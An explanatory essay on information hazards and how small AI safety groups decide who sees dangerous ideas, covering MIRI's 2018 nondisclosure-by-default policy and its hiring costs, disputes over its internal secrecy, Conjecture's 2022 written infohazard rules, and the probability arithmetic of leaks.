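# Who gets to see dangerous ideas: information hazards and access decisions in small AI safety research groups

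## What an information hazard is and what a small group has to decide

The usual definition of an information hazard comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011): a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Bostrom left out false information, though it can also do harm. The term now appears in official writing about AI, including the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which gives information hazards as one reason for the uncertainty about how much AI helps people make biological or chemical weapons. Researchers who worry about what a realistic study would reveal often test harmless stand-in tasks instead.

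Small research groups face the same problem with fewer resources. Some work on AI safety, which tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and others work on biosecurity, which tries to prevent serious harm from dangerous biology. Occasionally a member has an idea that the group would rather keep from spreading. The group still needs people to examine the idea, but each person it tells is another way the idea could get out.

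### Ideas, details and attention

Bostrom lists about thirty types of information hazard, including film spoilers and embarrassing facts, but only three matter much to a research group. An idea hazard is a general idea that creates danger even without a detailed specification. Bostrom's example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb, which might be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. A data hazard is specific information that creates danger, such as a blueprint or the genetic sequence of a pathogen. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to information that is already available but that few people have noticed.

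A group can black out technical details and still discuss a project, but it can't do this with a dangerous idea, because a one-line summary reveals it and even a meeting title may. People disagree about whether ideas or details deserve more worry. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, in an essay on biosecurity for the Effective Altruism Forum, note that a lack of technical detail has historically held back biological weapons programmes, especially poorly funded ones. The biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis, quoted in a digest of writing on the subject by the project incubator Nonlinear, finds it easy to imagine a case where the first insight is harder than all the steps after it. Both are probably right about different technologies, and a group may not be able to tell which case it is in without revealing the idea to an expert.

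Attention is the easiest of the three to overlook. Bostrom points out that a would-be attacker must search through an enormous number of possible ways to do harm, and that experts who discuss only the worst weaknesses do much of that searching for him. Visible secrecy has a similar effect, since an adversary who notices someone hiding something may infer that it is valuable.

### Harm to the hearer and harm to others

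"Infohazard", short for "information hazard", can mean information that harms the person who learns it or information that doesn't harm that person and becomes dangerous only as it spreads. People often confuse the two senses. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, argued for keeping "infohazard" for the first sense, and he used a new word, "exfohazard", for the second. *Can knowledge hurt you* matches "exfohazard" to an older academic term, "external information hazards". Both uses of "infohazard" survive. AI safety and biosecurity groups mostly worry about information that is dangerous because it spreads.

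The best-known supposed case of harm to the hearer is Roko's basilisk. In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko argued in a post that a future superintelligent AI might punish people who had foreseen it and not helped create it. If he was right, reading the argument put the reader at risk. Other users objected that an AI that already existed would gain nothing by punishing anyone for past decisions. Yudkowsky deleted the post anyway and banned the subject for several years. He later wrote that he had never thought Roko was right, but had feared that some variant of the argument might work and saw no benefit to anyone in reading about it.

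The ban backfired, according to the LessWrong wiki's page on *Roko's basilisk*. Outside sites took up the story, while LessWrong users could not explain on their own site that they didn't believe the argument. By 2014 the basilisk had appeared in *Slate* and the webcomic *xkcd*.

One odd incident is too little evidence that suppression always backfires. The same wiki page warns against drawing strong conclusions from it, and Nonlinear's digest raises a selection problem, because nobody hears about the suppression that worked. The episode does show how badly a public deletion can go when people have already read the post and the moderator has shouted at its author in capital letters. A group that restricts an idea from the start never has to delete it in public, but its choice of the first few readers then matters a lot.

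### Whom the group wants to keep out

A misuse idea is an idea about how someone could deliberately cause harm with a technology. Malicious people are the obvious ones to keep such ideas from. Crawford and colleagues suspect that biosecurity researchers greatly outnumber would-be attackers and are often better educated or more creative, so the researchers are likely to think of more misuse ideas. They also worry about careless people. In 1997 a rabbit disease began to spread in New Zealand after the government had refused to approve it for pest control, and the authorities believe that farmers smuggled it in. The farmers presumably meant no harm to people, but they disagreed with the decision and could act without permission. This situation is known as the unilateralist's curse, in which several people can each act alone, so one person's misjudgement is enough for the action to be taken.

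A capability-advancing idea is an insight that would help developers build more powerful AI sooner. It is an example of what Bostrom calls a development hazard, where progress itself causes harm even if nobody intends it. The person it should be kept from may be a competent, law-abiding employee of an AI company. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which asks how governments could police a halt to such research, Scher (2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance the frontier. Many ideas need little equipment. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations behind two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the computing power of fewer than eight high-end chips to develop. But many ideas that look good in small experiments fail at scale, and finding out which ones hold up takes far more hardware. The scarcity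 of skilled people will offer less protection as AI systems take over more of the research.

The same applicant can suit one channel and be wrong for another. An engineer at a leading AI company poses no special danger in a discussion of biological misuse, but is close to the worst possible reader for a new training method. An epidemiologist could do little with the training method, but may well have the skills to act on ideas about biological misuse. Capability-advancing ideas are awkward to handle because the people best able to judge whether they are any good are also the people who could use them.

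### The access decision

Before deciding who gets access to an idea, a group has to decide whether the idea needs guarding. Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as though it did not exist, because the benefits of open information are so large. Nonlinear's digest contains a rough screen for ideas about advanced technology or catastrophic risk. The group first considers potency, which is how much effect the information could have, on how many people and for how long. If potency is low, the group should share the information. If it is high, the group should consider how many others already know the information or soon will. If many do or will, controlling what people build makes more sense than controlling what they know. Only information that is both potent and rare needs tight control.

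If the idea passes that test and the group opens a restricted channel for it, perhaps a chat room or a shared folder, someone must decide who gets access. By default, the person who had the idea decides, and they may be too proud of it or too frightened by it to judge well.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, instead proposes a committee of the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no tie to the study, and at least one outside expert in the field. They fill in a form covering who could misuse the material, how likely and how harmful misuse would be, whether redaction or controlled sharing would help, what level of restriction applies, and when to review it. The members sign by name, and a public log records that a restriction exists. If anyone challenges the restriction, a committee with at least half new members reviews it again. Navaie argues that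 without such a procedure, an exception for hazardous information could become "a cover for selective opacity". The scheme is meant for published research claims and is awkward for a group of eight people, because the committee has to see the material to judge it, so every decision requires showing it to at least two more people.

The group also has to decide what each person sees. It can share part of the material, or share all of it with only some people. Crawford and colleagues think that, for some ideas, telling one key researcher gives almost all the benefit while avoiding most of the risk. Corey Wood, who compiled Nonlinear's digest, asks how anyone decides whom to tell but does not answer the question.

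The group also has to decide what people may repeat. A promise of secrecy needs an exception for things the listener already knew or later works out alone, since otherwise hearing a secret could keep a researcher from working in part of their own field. Crawford and colleagues add that some people who would never misuse information themselves are still risky to tell, because their job rewards them for passing it on or because they habitually underrate danger.

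Ending access is the hardest part to do properly. A group can close a former member's account, but that person still has the knowledge, which may become more dangerous over time. For example, researchers published the genome of one deadly virus before anyone could print DNA cheaply.

### The newcomer, the mentor and the outside critic

Three sorts of people regularly seek access. The first is the newcomer, who wants to join the work and has little or no record in it. Newcomers bring labour and a fresh look at old assumptions, and a field that turns them all away eventually runs out of people. Crawford and colleagues describe how secrecy makes it harder for someone starting out to find information, funding or a mentor. They also imagine frustrated outsiders setting up a rival discussion group with much looser rules. The main risk of admitting newcomers is poor judgment, since they may not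 recognise a dangerous idea when they have one, or may talk about it to the wrong person.

Mentors, the experienced researchers who guide newcomers and read their drafts, can steer beginners away from dangerous research, but it is hard to do this without saying what the research is. Crawford and colleagues describe a case in which a careful researcher drops a project because of its possible consequences, then mentions it in passing, and an over-optimistic colleague takes it up. Mentors often have students or employers elsewhere too, so there are more places where they might let something slip.

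An outside critic is valuable because they have no stake in the project and may think the whole thing mistaken. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on insiders for whom "access to deeper secrets conveys higher status", which gives them a personal reason to find secrecy necessary. AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, may already have too little outside checking. Navaie looked at ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or adversarial test of its main claim, though ten papers read by one person are weak evidence. The risk of involving a critic is that criticism normally happens in public, and a critic who concludes that the danger is exaggerated has little reason to stay quiet about it.

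In the early 1970s, Janet Mertz, a graduate student, mentioned to people outside her laboratory that it might use a virus to carry bacterial DNA into animal cells. Robert Pollack, a biologist elsewhere, heard about the plan and told her supervisor, Paul Berg, that it looked unsafe. Crawford and colleagues write that the laboratory had not fully thought the danger through until then. If a strict rule of silence had kept Mertz from discussing the plan, Pollack would not have known to object.

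### The tools, and what a small group lacks

Organisations that keep secrets rely on a few standard tools. Vetting means checking a person's identity, record, judgment and purpose before granting access. Need-to-know is the rule that a person learns something only if their task requires it. An access list is the written record of who knows a given secret. A compartment is a body of sensitive information closed to anyone not on its access list, even trusted colleagues.

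The US government gives people access to classified information only if they have both a favourable decision on their eligibility and a need-to-know, so passing a background check is not enough. Both conditions appear in *Executive Order 13526*, which sets the rules for classified information, and in a separate order, *Access to Classified Information*. *Executive Order 13526* also requires a signed nondisclosure agreement.

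Groups limit access even among trusted people partly because each additional person who knows a secret makes a leak more likely. Suppose each person has a 2% chance of letting it out, independently of the others. With *n* people, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 18% for ten people and 45% for thirty. Better vetting lowers the 2%, and compartmentalizing information lowers *n*. With an access list, the group knows what *n* is and whom to ask after a leak.

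A small research group can copy the procedures of this system, but it has very little of the state's power to investigate people. A state can look into an applicant's past and use official records. The CIA and the National Security Agency also require polygraph tests of all their staff, although Scher notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs screen people reliably, so even state vetting has limits. A research group can call a referee and read what the applicant has written online.

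A small group also has weaker penalties than a government. Everyone with access to US classified information receives training on the criminal, civil and administrative sanctions for failing to protect it. A small group can usually do no more than dismiss someone or stop inviting them. It may ask for a signed agreement, but enforcing it might mean arguing in court about the information the group wants to keep secret.

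Classified material also may not leave official premises without authorisation, and agencies must keep unauthorised people out of the computer systems that hold it. A small group is more likely to keep its secrets on members' own laptops and a commercial chat service. One commenter on *Publishing alignment research and infohazards*, a LessWrong discussion, doubted that any vetting or security a community could set up would stop a determined government. If so, its secrets would be safe from everyone except the most capable and dangerous readers. The objection is fair if the group fears an intelligence agency. But the feared reader is often a careless colleague, or an engineer at an AI company who would use the idea if anyone mentioned it, and a short access list and a habit of discretion may protect quite well against people like that.

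## MIRI's private research from 2018, and how secrecy worked inside the institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit, co-founded by Yudkowsky, that works on the danger advanced AI could pose to humanity. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update* (2018) that most of the institute's research would from then on be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit to safety. Results that nobody considered for release would therefore stay private too.

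Much of the work was far from anything a company could use. Soares calls its aim deconfusion, by which he means making it possible for people to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. For example, infinity confused the best mathematicians of 1700, but a student today can handle it because later mathematicians found better concepts. In 2017 MIRI had begun several projects with this aim. One was a search for new foundations for AI that people could understand and direct more easily than gradient descent, which trains neural networks through repeated small corrections. Soares described the themes of these projects but withheld the technical details.

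### Why MIRI closed its research

Soares's main worry was that nobody can tell in advance whether a basic insight will lead to advances in capabilities. He compares interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates with a lower and an upper bound, so that the user knows how large the error can be. It makes computation safer but never faster. Probability theory can't by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but researchers relied on it to discover the methods that can. If MIRI's insights resembled interval arithmetic, the institute ought to spread them as widely as possible, but if they resembled probability theory, publishing them might hasten the systems MIRI feared. Since the consequences of an insight may take five or ten years to appear, he favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

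This argument is weaker if powerful AI is close, because a deep new theory would then have little time to influence how companies build AI. Soares accepted that, but MIRI's staff disagreed about how much time was left, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if time was short.

Members of a later private team that worked with Soares expressed the same worry in numbers. If sharing ideas carries a fixed 15% chance of greatly advancing AI capabilities, whether or not the project succeeds, a team with a small chance of success could easily do more harm than good. But people can hardly tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance in matters like this, and whether the project does more harm than good depends on which it is.

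Soares also wanted researchers to stop censoring themselves. Many, himself included, had noticed themselves flinching from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. So MIRI tried closed retreats and closed research rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would leave except, perhaps, after a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" and with everyone's support. The researchers reported thinking more freely there and getting further in their brainstorming.

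That is some evidence, but it consists of people's impressions of their own thinking, and secrecy is not the only difference between a retreat and an office. MIRI's chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that small research retreats seem to produce unusually good conversations, and he attributed much of this to their novelty and fixed length. Researchers who spent the pandemic living and working together in the countryside also felt that their work moved faster. Some of what people enjoyed about the closed retreats may therefore have come from the retreat format rather than the secrecy.

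The rule also let researchers share an idea with colleagues first and judge whether it was safe only when someone proposed releasing it. Cautious researchers had previously felt obliged to make that judgment before telling colleagues. Soares admits that some of the earlier fears looked paranoid or silly on reflection. He quotes Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, who recalled how anxiously the institute had checked logical induction before publishing it. Logical induction is a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, and it involved no practical engineering. Researchers abandon many ideas long before anyone wants to publish them, so a group that checks ideas only before release has far fewer to check.

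MIRI's other reasons for keeping research private had little to do with danger. It was in a hurry, writing papers takes time, and outsiders rarely used its theories. Soares compared its research to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who discovered a great deal about electromagnetism. Most scientists could skip the notebooks and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce those discoveries to a few equations.

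MIRI's fear of helping AI developers is a little hard to reconcile with its other reasons for secrecy, since the same unfinished ideas are supposed to be too obscure to help anyone and too powerful to release. These can both be true if an idea is useless now but matters in ten years. Still, it is hard to argue anyone out of a policy with so many justifications, because even a result that turns out to be harmless can stay private if nobody has time to write it up.

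### Five costs, and hiring for hidden work

Soares expected the policy to have five major drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers, because sharing less work gives people fewer chances to try collaborating and see who fits. Researchers elsewhere would progress more slowly without MIRI's insights. MIRI would get less scientific feedback from visitors and outside colleagues. Donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved funding. Secrecy would also create social difficulties and administrative work. He promised to work hard on the hiring problem, was not very worried about slowing others down, and expected MIRI to face the other three drawbacks in full. He still thought that, on balance, the policy would speed up MIRI's research significantly.

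The loss of donors is the easiest drawback of secrecy to check, though it doesn't show in MIRI's total spending, which rose from about $3.75 million in 2018 to a little over $7.4 million in 2020. Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, which had given MIRI $4.38 million in 2020 by that December. Everyone outside MIRI's two main institutional funders had given only about $1.1 million. Perhaps large funders mind secrecy less because they can ask questions in private.

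Hiring was harder, because applicants had to decide whether to join a project they could not read about. Soares suggested that they use MIRI's older, public research as a guide, since anyone who found logical induction dull would probably find the new work dull too. That guide became less reliable over time, and two years later Bourgon warned that MIRI's public work was generally not representative of its research as a whole.

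MIRI made up for this with a lot of personal contact. With the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques, it ran four-and-a-half-day workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists. They were open only to people whom MIRI's recruiter, Buck Shlegeris, thought were probably strong enough technically to hire. Candidates could also talk to Shlegeris or another staff member, apply for a summer programme, or come as interns.

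According to MIRI's review of 2018, the institute ran eight workshops that year. One participant joined the staff full-time, four became interns, and about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year. MIRI also took on nine research interns, for about two and a half months each, and was keen to hire three of them. It had originally aimed to add ten researchers by the end of 2019, but by the time of the review Bourgon thought six to eight more likely. These results are respectable for a small institute that had stopped sharing most of its work, though it was spending heavily on recruitment to get them.

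An internship is the best test on this list because the institute can watch someone do research for weeks. It is also the hardest to combine with secrecy, since the intern has to see some of the research. Soares recommended internships mainly to mathematicians interested in MIRI's older research, and less to engineers who wanted to join the new projects, although the institute did recruit some engineers as interns.

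One internship applicant took a quiz, had two hour-long calls with a researcher, completed a paid two-day programming task and attended a workshop, but still did not know what he would be doing if MIRI hired him. In some of the workshop exercises, he was asked to talk honestly about his feelings and personal problems in front of people who would help decide whether he got the job. MIRI turned him down a few days later. His programming had been good, but the recruiter had doubts about his background in AI safety, which the workshop seemed to confirm. A group that can't let candidates try the real work has to rely more on how they come across in conversation.

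Viktoriya describes a worse experience in *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next*. She applied for a software engineering post in February 2020, and MIRI rejected her after a quiz. The recruiter offered a list of tasks that might change his mind, each about a week's work, and she did one. Two months later she heard that the pandemic had disrupted hiring and that MIRI would contact her when hiring resumed. By June 2022 MIRI had not contacted her, and she suspected it had stopped needing programmers.

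A former member of staff replied that nobody had checked whether applicants were being overlooked, and that many probably waited a long time or never got an answer. So the silence was mostly ordinary disorganisation, but secrecy made it harder for Viktoriya to interpret. With little current research to read, she judged the institute by an out-of-date website and a handful of people's stories. MIRI announced in December 2020 that it was moving away from its engineering-heavy projects, which gives her suspicion some support, but an applicant that spring had little chance of foreseeing the change.

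### Secrecy between colleagues

MIRI's 2018 policy restricted sharing research outside the institute but let people discuss it inside. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, describes secrecy between colleagues before the policy was publicly announced. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she writes that MIRI became very secretive around 2017, as people there came to expect powerful AI sooner. By her account, many researchers were working on secret projects, about which she learned almost nothing. MIRI told her and others not to ask one another what they were working on, because a person with a secret project might then have to reveal that they had one. They were supposed to discuss their projects with an executive, who could connect people doing similar work.

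This goes further than need-to-know, which would have kept Taylor from learning what a secret project contained. The rule she describes also hid who had one. It made the executive responsible for noticing every useful connection, and among ten researchers there are 45 possible pairs. An executive who doesn't understand two projects well will not see that they overlap, and the researchers can't point it out because neither knows about the other. (The AI company Conjecture later gave part of this job to written access lists.)

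People at MIRI also discouraged Taylor from publishing a blog post estimating when powerful AI would arrive, because they thought a serious conversation on the subject would make it arrive sooner. The post would have contained no new method for building anything, so at most they feared an attention hazard. She later published similar forecasts elsewhere and invites readers to judge how dangerous they are. She also found that restrictions like these made it hard to discuss the restrictions themselves.

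Soares replied that he believed Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but he disputed her understanding of some conversations. She had described him as saying that "we" must carry out a certain plan to prevent an AI catastrophe. He said that by "we" he had meant humanity, and that the plan was only the best concrete example he had at the time. He did not address the rule about projects.

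The argument resumed in the comments on Taylor's follow-up post, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021). Soares called many of her claims "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted" and responded only to the passages that cited him. Taylor answered that nobody's memory is perfect and corrected one of her factual mistakes. She also accepted that not everyone remembered a policy she recalled hearing about at a meeting. Another commenter, who felt she had misrepresented him twice, estimated a more than 50% chance that any given summary of hers was a misinterpretation.

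These objections are strongest against her accounts of what particular people meant in private. An instruction to several researchers is harder to misunderstand than a remark about saving the world, and Soares was well placed to deny that MIRI had given it. He did not address the point in that first reply, but this does not confirm her account. Outsiders have only her four-year-old memory of the rule, and her former colleagues remember other aspects of that period differently.

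Vanessa Kosoy, a MIRI research associate, first learned of the rule from Taylor's account, and she objected to it as Taylor described it. She could accept that some secrets might be for some employees only, but she thought it "very extreme" to send people through an executive because even the existence of a secret project was too dangerous to mention.

Others found the secrecy unremarkable. People who do classified work for the US government often can't discuss a project with colleagues in the same small team, and sometimes can't admit that it exists. A group may also have reason to make secrecy rules early, because by the time it knows that it has a dangerous secret, it may be too late. Some researchers may prefer to say nothing, since that is easier than remembering what they are allowed to say.

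But MIRI could have chosen a milder rule, letting people say that they were on a secret project without saying which one. That would reveal only who was doing secret work, and it is hard to see how anyone could get from that to an insight about AI. A foreign intelligence service might like to know whom to watch, but the actual rule stopped people from telling colleagues whom MIRI had already chosen to hire. It also hindered free internal discussion, which Soares would soon give as a main reason for keeping outsiders out.

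### What became of the research

At the end of 2019 MIRI reported steady progress on its private projects but disappointing concrete results. A year later it published Soares's verdict that the part he had been most excited about, the search for new foundations, had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He could not say whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. The work failed partly because it moved too slowly for the time he thought was left. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) used milder terms, reporting less concrete progress than expected. Some staff left and others tried to rescue the projects. Most of the institute's other research remained nondisclosed by default.

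Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee speaking only for himself, was later blunter in a discussion of the institute's 2025 fundraiser. He thought the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been "absolutely the right bet" but had produced essentially nothing. Those dates are later than the original projects, so he may have meant the attempts to rescue them or a successor.

MIRI's 2024 strategy update describes several years of reorienting after the engineering work ended. By the end of that year, MIRI was hiring for communications and for technical governance, which studies how rules on AI could work in practice. It now publishes a good deal. *Announcing* (2026), published in June, reported six new governance papers and a news channel called AI StopWatch. In October, MIRI updated a public memo that collects Chinese statements on governing AI. Soares now looks to politics for a solution. In *'Se eu estiver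 certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), an interview with the Brazilian magazine Exame, he proposed that the United States and China track advanced chips as they would fissile material.

This openness is weak evidence of whether MIRI came to regret its secrecy. Governance papers only have an effect if people read them, so MIRI has to publish them, and it now does less of the technical work that the rule was meant to protect.

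### Judging the policy from outside

Soares's one testable prediction was that secrecy would speed up the research. Two years later he thought the research had been too slow. This seems to count against the policy, but nobody knows how the same projects would have gone in the open, and a speculative search for new foundations for AI was always likely to fail. Taylor believes that MIRI's private research was worse than its earlier public research, but she left in 2017, so she can't have seen most of it, and she acknowledges that disillusionment may have influenced her view.

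It is even harder to say whether the policy prevented any harm, because outsiders can't tell whether the projects produced anything dangerous. If nothing worked, there may have been little for an AI company to use, and so little harm to prevent. But the projects may also have produced a few dangerous partial results, which the policy kept private.

The policy also removed one way to check MIRI's progress. Scott Garrabrant, who led MIRI's older line of research, had predicted its progress for 2018 in five areas, on a scale where 1 meant limited and 3 meant modest. By MIRI's own comparison, the published work fell short of his predictions in three areas and matched them in two. But more of the research had stayed private than Garrabrant expected, so the shortfall might have meant slow progress or just less publication. MIRI made no such predictions for 2019 because it could not foresee what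 it would disclose.

Soares gave three explanations for the failure: poor execution, a hard problem and a flawed theory. Outside critics might have helped with the third, since they are often good at finding flaws in a theory, but they could have done little about the other two. In 2018 MIRI accepted that keeping its research private would mean losing their feedback, and it can't now find out how much that feedback would have helped.

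MIRI's secrecy also hurt other researchers. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* calls the secrecy understandable, but complains that in some areas nobody outside the institute really knows what it tried, or why it failed or succeeded. Someone who has the same idea today may spend years on it without knowing that a well-funded team has already given up on it.

MIRI had some reason to hesitate to publish in 2020, even though the project had failed. Many of its staff, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory behind the work, and if the theory succeeded, it might also help AI developers. That reason gets weaker as the years pass and the institute moves on to other things. But under the rule, results stay private until somebody decides otherwise, and Soares set no date for reviewing them.

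## Conjecture's written access rules of 2022

Conjecture, a for-profit AI safety company in London founded by Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour, published its internal secrecy rules in July 2022, only a few months after it started work. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) includes everything except the computer security arrangements, along with worked examples and some of the reasoning. By contrast, much of what outsiders know about secrecy between colleagues at MIRI comes from one former employee's memory, which others dispute.

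Leahy had earlier co-founded EleutherAI, an online collective that builds language models and gives them away, and had found it hard to contain information in such an open community. At Conjecture he wanted people to share information deliberately, but he did not want to make sharing as hard as possible.

Conjecture published the rules for three reasons. It wanted outsiders to be able to shame it if it broke them. It hoped other organisations would adopt similar rules, so that researchers from two companies could talk without first negotiating what was secret. It also wanted criticism, and it received some.

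### What the rules cover

The policy applies only to ideas that advance AI capabilities. Conjecture expected to have some, because research on making AI safe can also reveal ways to make it more powerful. The policy does not cover ideas about misuse or information that would merely embarrass the company.

Conjecture gives five examples of information that staff should presume hazardous. Three are code, a technique or a theory that makes neural networks train faster. The other two concern published techniques for faster training. Staff should not let outsiders learn that Conjecture has used one, or even that it is interested in one. The concern is an attention hazard, since researchers ignore most published techniques but might look again at one that a company had picked out.

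All information belongs to one of three levels. Staff may share secret information only with specific people, private information only with specific groups, and public information with anyone. A group might be everyone at Conjecture, or Conjecture plus another safety organisation. Some groups are loosely defined, because Conjecture does not have time to formally track every conversation. Conjecture tells staff to use the private level sparingly, since the public and secret levels are clearer.

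Staff apply these levels to whole projects and code repositories where they can, and to single ideas only as an exception, because a few secrets are easier to keep track of than many. This makes harmless material secret when it belongs to the same project or repository as something dangerous. To reduce this, the members of a secret project can agree in writing on a whitelist of facts that may be shared more widely, and those facts then count as private.

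This works better for code than for ideas, because a company can lock a repository but researchers can share an idea in any conversation. In one of Conjecture's examples, an employee is at an informal gathering where someone brings up an excellent idea related to the employee's secret project, and the two may never meet again. The employee may ask how far the other person has got with the idea but must not discuss the project, and Conjecture accepts that the opportunity may be lost as a result.

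Every secret or private project at Conjecture has an access document that records who knows about the project and what is on the whitelist. Conjecture concedes that the document is a small security risk, presumably because it would tell a thief whom to approach, but thinks the company can't coordinate without it.

One person, the infohazard coordinator, had access to every secret and private project. In 2022 this was Leahy, the chief executive. Staff could go to him when they were unsure about something, and Conjecture thought that whoever ran the company should know everything it was working on and everything it was deliberately not working on.

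Conjecture employees may tell colleagues that they are on a secret project, but not which one. MIRI could have chosen this milder rule. Conjecture would still prefer that people without a need to know not learn how many secret projects exist or who works on them, and it advises staff not to raise the subject. If someone asks directly, staff should admit that they are following a policy that hides things and explain why.

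The company designed all this to prevent accidents, and left spies to a later policy.

### How a newcomer joins a secret project

Suppose an engineer has just joined Conjecture and could help with a secret project. She can't apply to join it, because she isn't supposed to know what it is. Someone already on the project has to propose her.

Whoever proposes a new project member first discusses the candidate with the project leader and then tells all the current members, who can object. If anyone does, the coordinator makes the final decision. If nobody objects, the coordinator can still veto the candidate, but he is supposed to do so only when he has private information that makes her a bad choice. Once a candidate is approved, the members add her name to the access document and she can open the project's folder. A rejected candidate may never find out that she was considered.

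None of these steps requires anyone to check the candidate's record or call a referee, so the procedure relies on whatever Conjecture found out when it hired her. The only written criterion members have is need-to-know. Elsewhere in the policy, Conjecture advises particular caution when talking to AI capabilities engineers, executives, public figures, and people who have shared hazardous information before or don't take the subject seriously. Members could reasonably apply the same advice to a candidate, but they aren't required to.

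The veto is hard to check. The coordinator might, for example, block someone because she is already on another secret project and the two together would tell her too much. He couldn't explain this to the members without revealing the other project, so they couldn't tell whether he had a good reason or simply disliked her.

An access document may also include people from other organisations, so a mentor or outside critic could see a secret project without joining the company. If Conjecture runs the project jointly with another organisation, that organisation's coordinator gets access too.

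Private information is much easier to get, and sharing it requires no vote. Before telling someone, an employee checks whether anyone else in that person's group already has the information and talks through the precautions. Afterwards, the employee tells colleagues at Conjecture that they have shared it.

### Talking, signing and keeping quiet

Once the engineer is on the project, she will learn most of it by talking to people, because Conjecture's default for secret and private projects is to share information aloud and avoid messages and documents where possible. Writing often leaves traces that the writer doesn't notice. Google Docs, for instance, keeps a document's editing history, so a reader may be able to recover a deleted passage.

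This makes admitting newcomers more work. Conjecture acknowledges that written material is easier to absorb and can serve any number of readers. Without it, someone has to brief each new member in person, and what the new member learns depends on who gives the briefing and how well that person remembers the material. An outside critic would have an even harder time, since finding the flaw in an argument usually requires rereading the exact wording.

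Conjecture asks employees and interns to sign nondisclosure agreements that repeat the policy. Anyone who intentionally breaks the policy, including senior leaders, is fired immediately. The coordinator decides whether a leak was intentional, and everyone who knows the secret can see how he reached his decision. If Leahy himself were the suspect, Alfour would judge the case, perhaps with outside help.

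Conjecture promised to be lenient about mistakes, particularly in the first few months. It wanted staff to report slips as fast as possible so that it could improve the rules. Nobody would lose their job for raising a concern in good faith unless the leak was especially serious. Employees who had said too much were supposed to tell the project leader and the coordinator before going back to the people who heard it.

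The two rules conflict slightly. People will report slips only if they feel safe doing so, but the difference between a slip and an intentional leak depends on the speaker's intent, which the chief executive judges. Someone who told a friend a little more than they should have, partly on purpose, therefore has a good reason to keep quiet.

Conjecture also worried about how secrecy affects people. Its staff were mostly young immigrants who did much of their socialising with colleagues, often by talking about projects. It said a leak was more likely when a person's main work was secret, when the project was long or frightening, or when trusted friends were not on the list. It considered giving people some open work alongside the secret work, or adding a trusted person to a project for emotional support, who would know its outline but no technical details. It guaranteed none of this, though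 two staff members volunteered as confidants.

The same passage also takes the harsher view that the difficulty of keeping secrets "should be embraced" and that the company should generally not employ people who struggle with it. This gives a candidate who thinks the policy might make her unhappy a reason not to say so at the interview. Conjecture admits it can't reliably screen out people who will struggle, because most people can't predict how they will cope.

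### The arithmetic of leaks

Conjecture's main argument for restricting access within the company is that trust does not scale. If each of *n* people independently keeps all the secrets with probability *p*, the chance that everyone does is *p*ⁿ. For 30 people, Conjecture calculates that this chance is 74% if each person is 99% reliable, 21% at 95%, and 4% at 90%.

Conjecture concludes from this that secrets shared with the whole company will leak. That is right for the two lower figures, but at 99% the secrets would probably not leak. So the conclusion depends on how reliable people are, and Conjecture offers no evidence about that.

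The chance of keeping a secret also depends on how long it has to last, which the calculation leaves out. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping quiet for one year, and each year's risk is independent, there is only about a 5% chance that all 30 people keep quiet for ten years. Conjecture notes elsewhere that old secrets are harder to keep, and takes some grim comfort from expecting powerful AI soon.

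The table shows the chance that nobody leaks for groups of different sizes.

| Reliability of each person | 8 people | 9 people | 30 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 91% | 74% |
| 98% | 85% | 83% | 55% |
| 95% | 66% | 63% | 21% |
| 90% | 43% | 39% | 4% |

Under the formula, adding the new engineer multiplies the chance that nobody leaks by her own reliability. If eight people at 98% each admit a ninth who is just as reliable, that chance falls from 85.1% to 83.4%, so she adds about 1.7 percentage points of risk. If she is only 90% reliable, she adds 8.5 points, five times as much, so by this calculation her reliability matters much more than the increase in group size.

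Admitting a good colleague is easy to justify when it lowers the chance of keeping the secret by 1.7 percentage points, and so is admitting the next one. Each addition lowers the chance slightly less than the one before, because the secret is more likely to be out already. But if the group keeps adding people until it has 30 members, its chance of keeping the secret falls from 85% to 55%, even though no single admission looked reckless. The access document helps because it shows members how many people they have let in so far.

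The assumption that people leak independently is doubtful. Conjecture's staff used the same software and went to the same parties, and they might all misunderstand the same rule. Leaks with a common cause tend to happen together, so the chance that nobody leaks is higher than it would be if leaks were independent.

For example, suppose 30 people are each 95% reliable, but most of the danger comes from one badly protected document that they all use. There is a 4% chance that everyone's secrets leak through the document at once, and individual slips make up the rest of each person's 5% risk. The chance that nothing leaks is then about 70%, compared with 21% under the simple formula. Cutting the list to eight people would raise the 70% to 88%, but the group could remove the 4% risk only by fixing the document.

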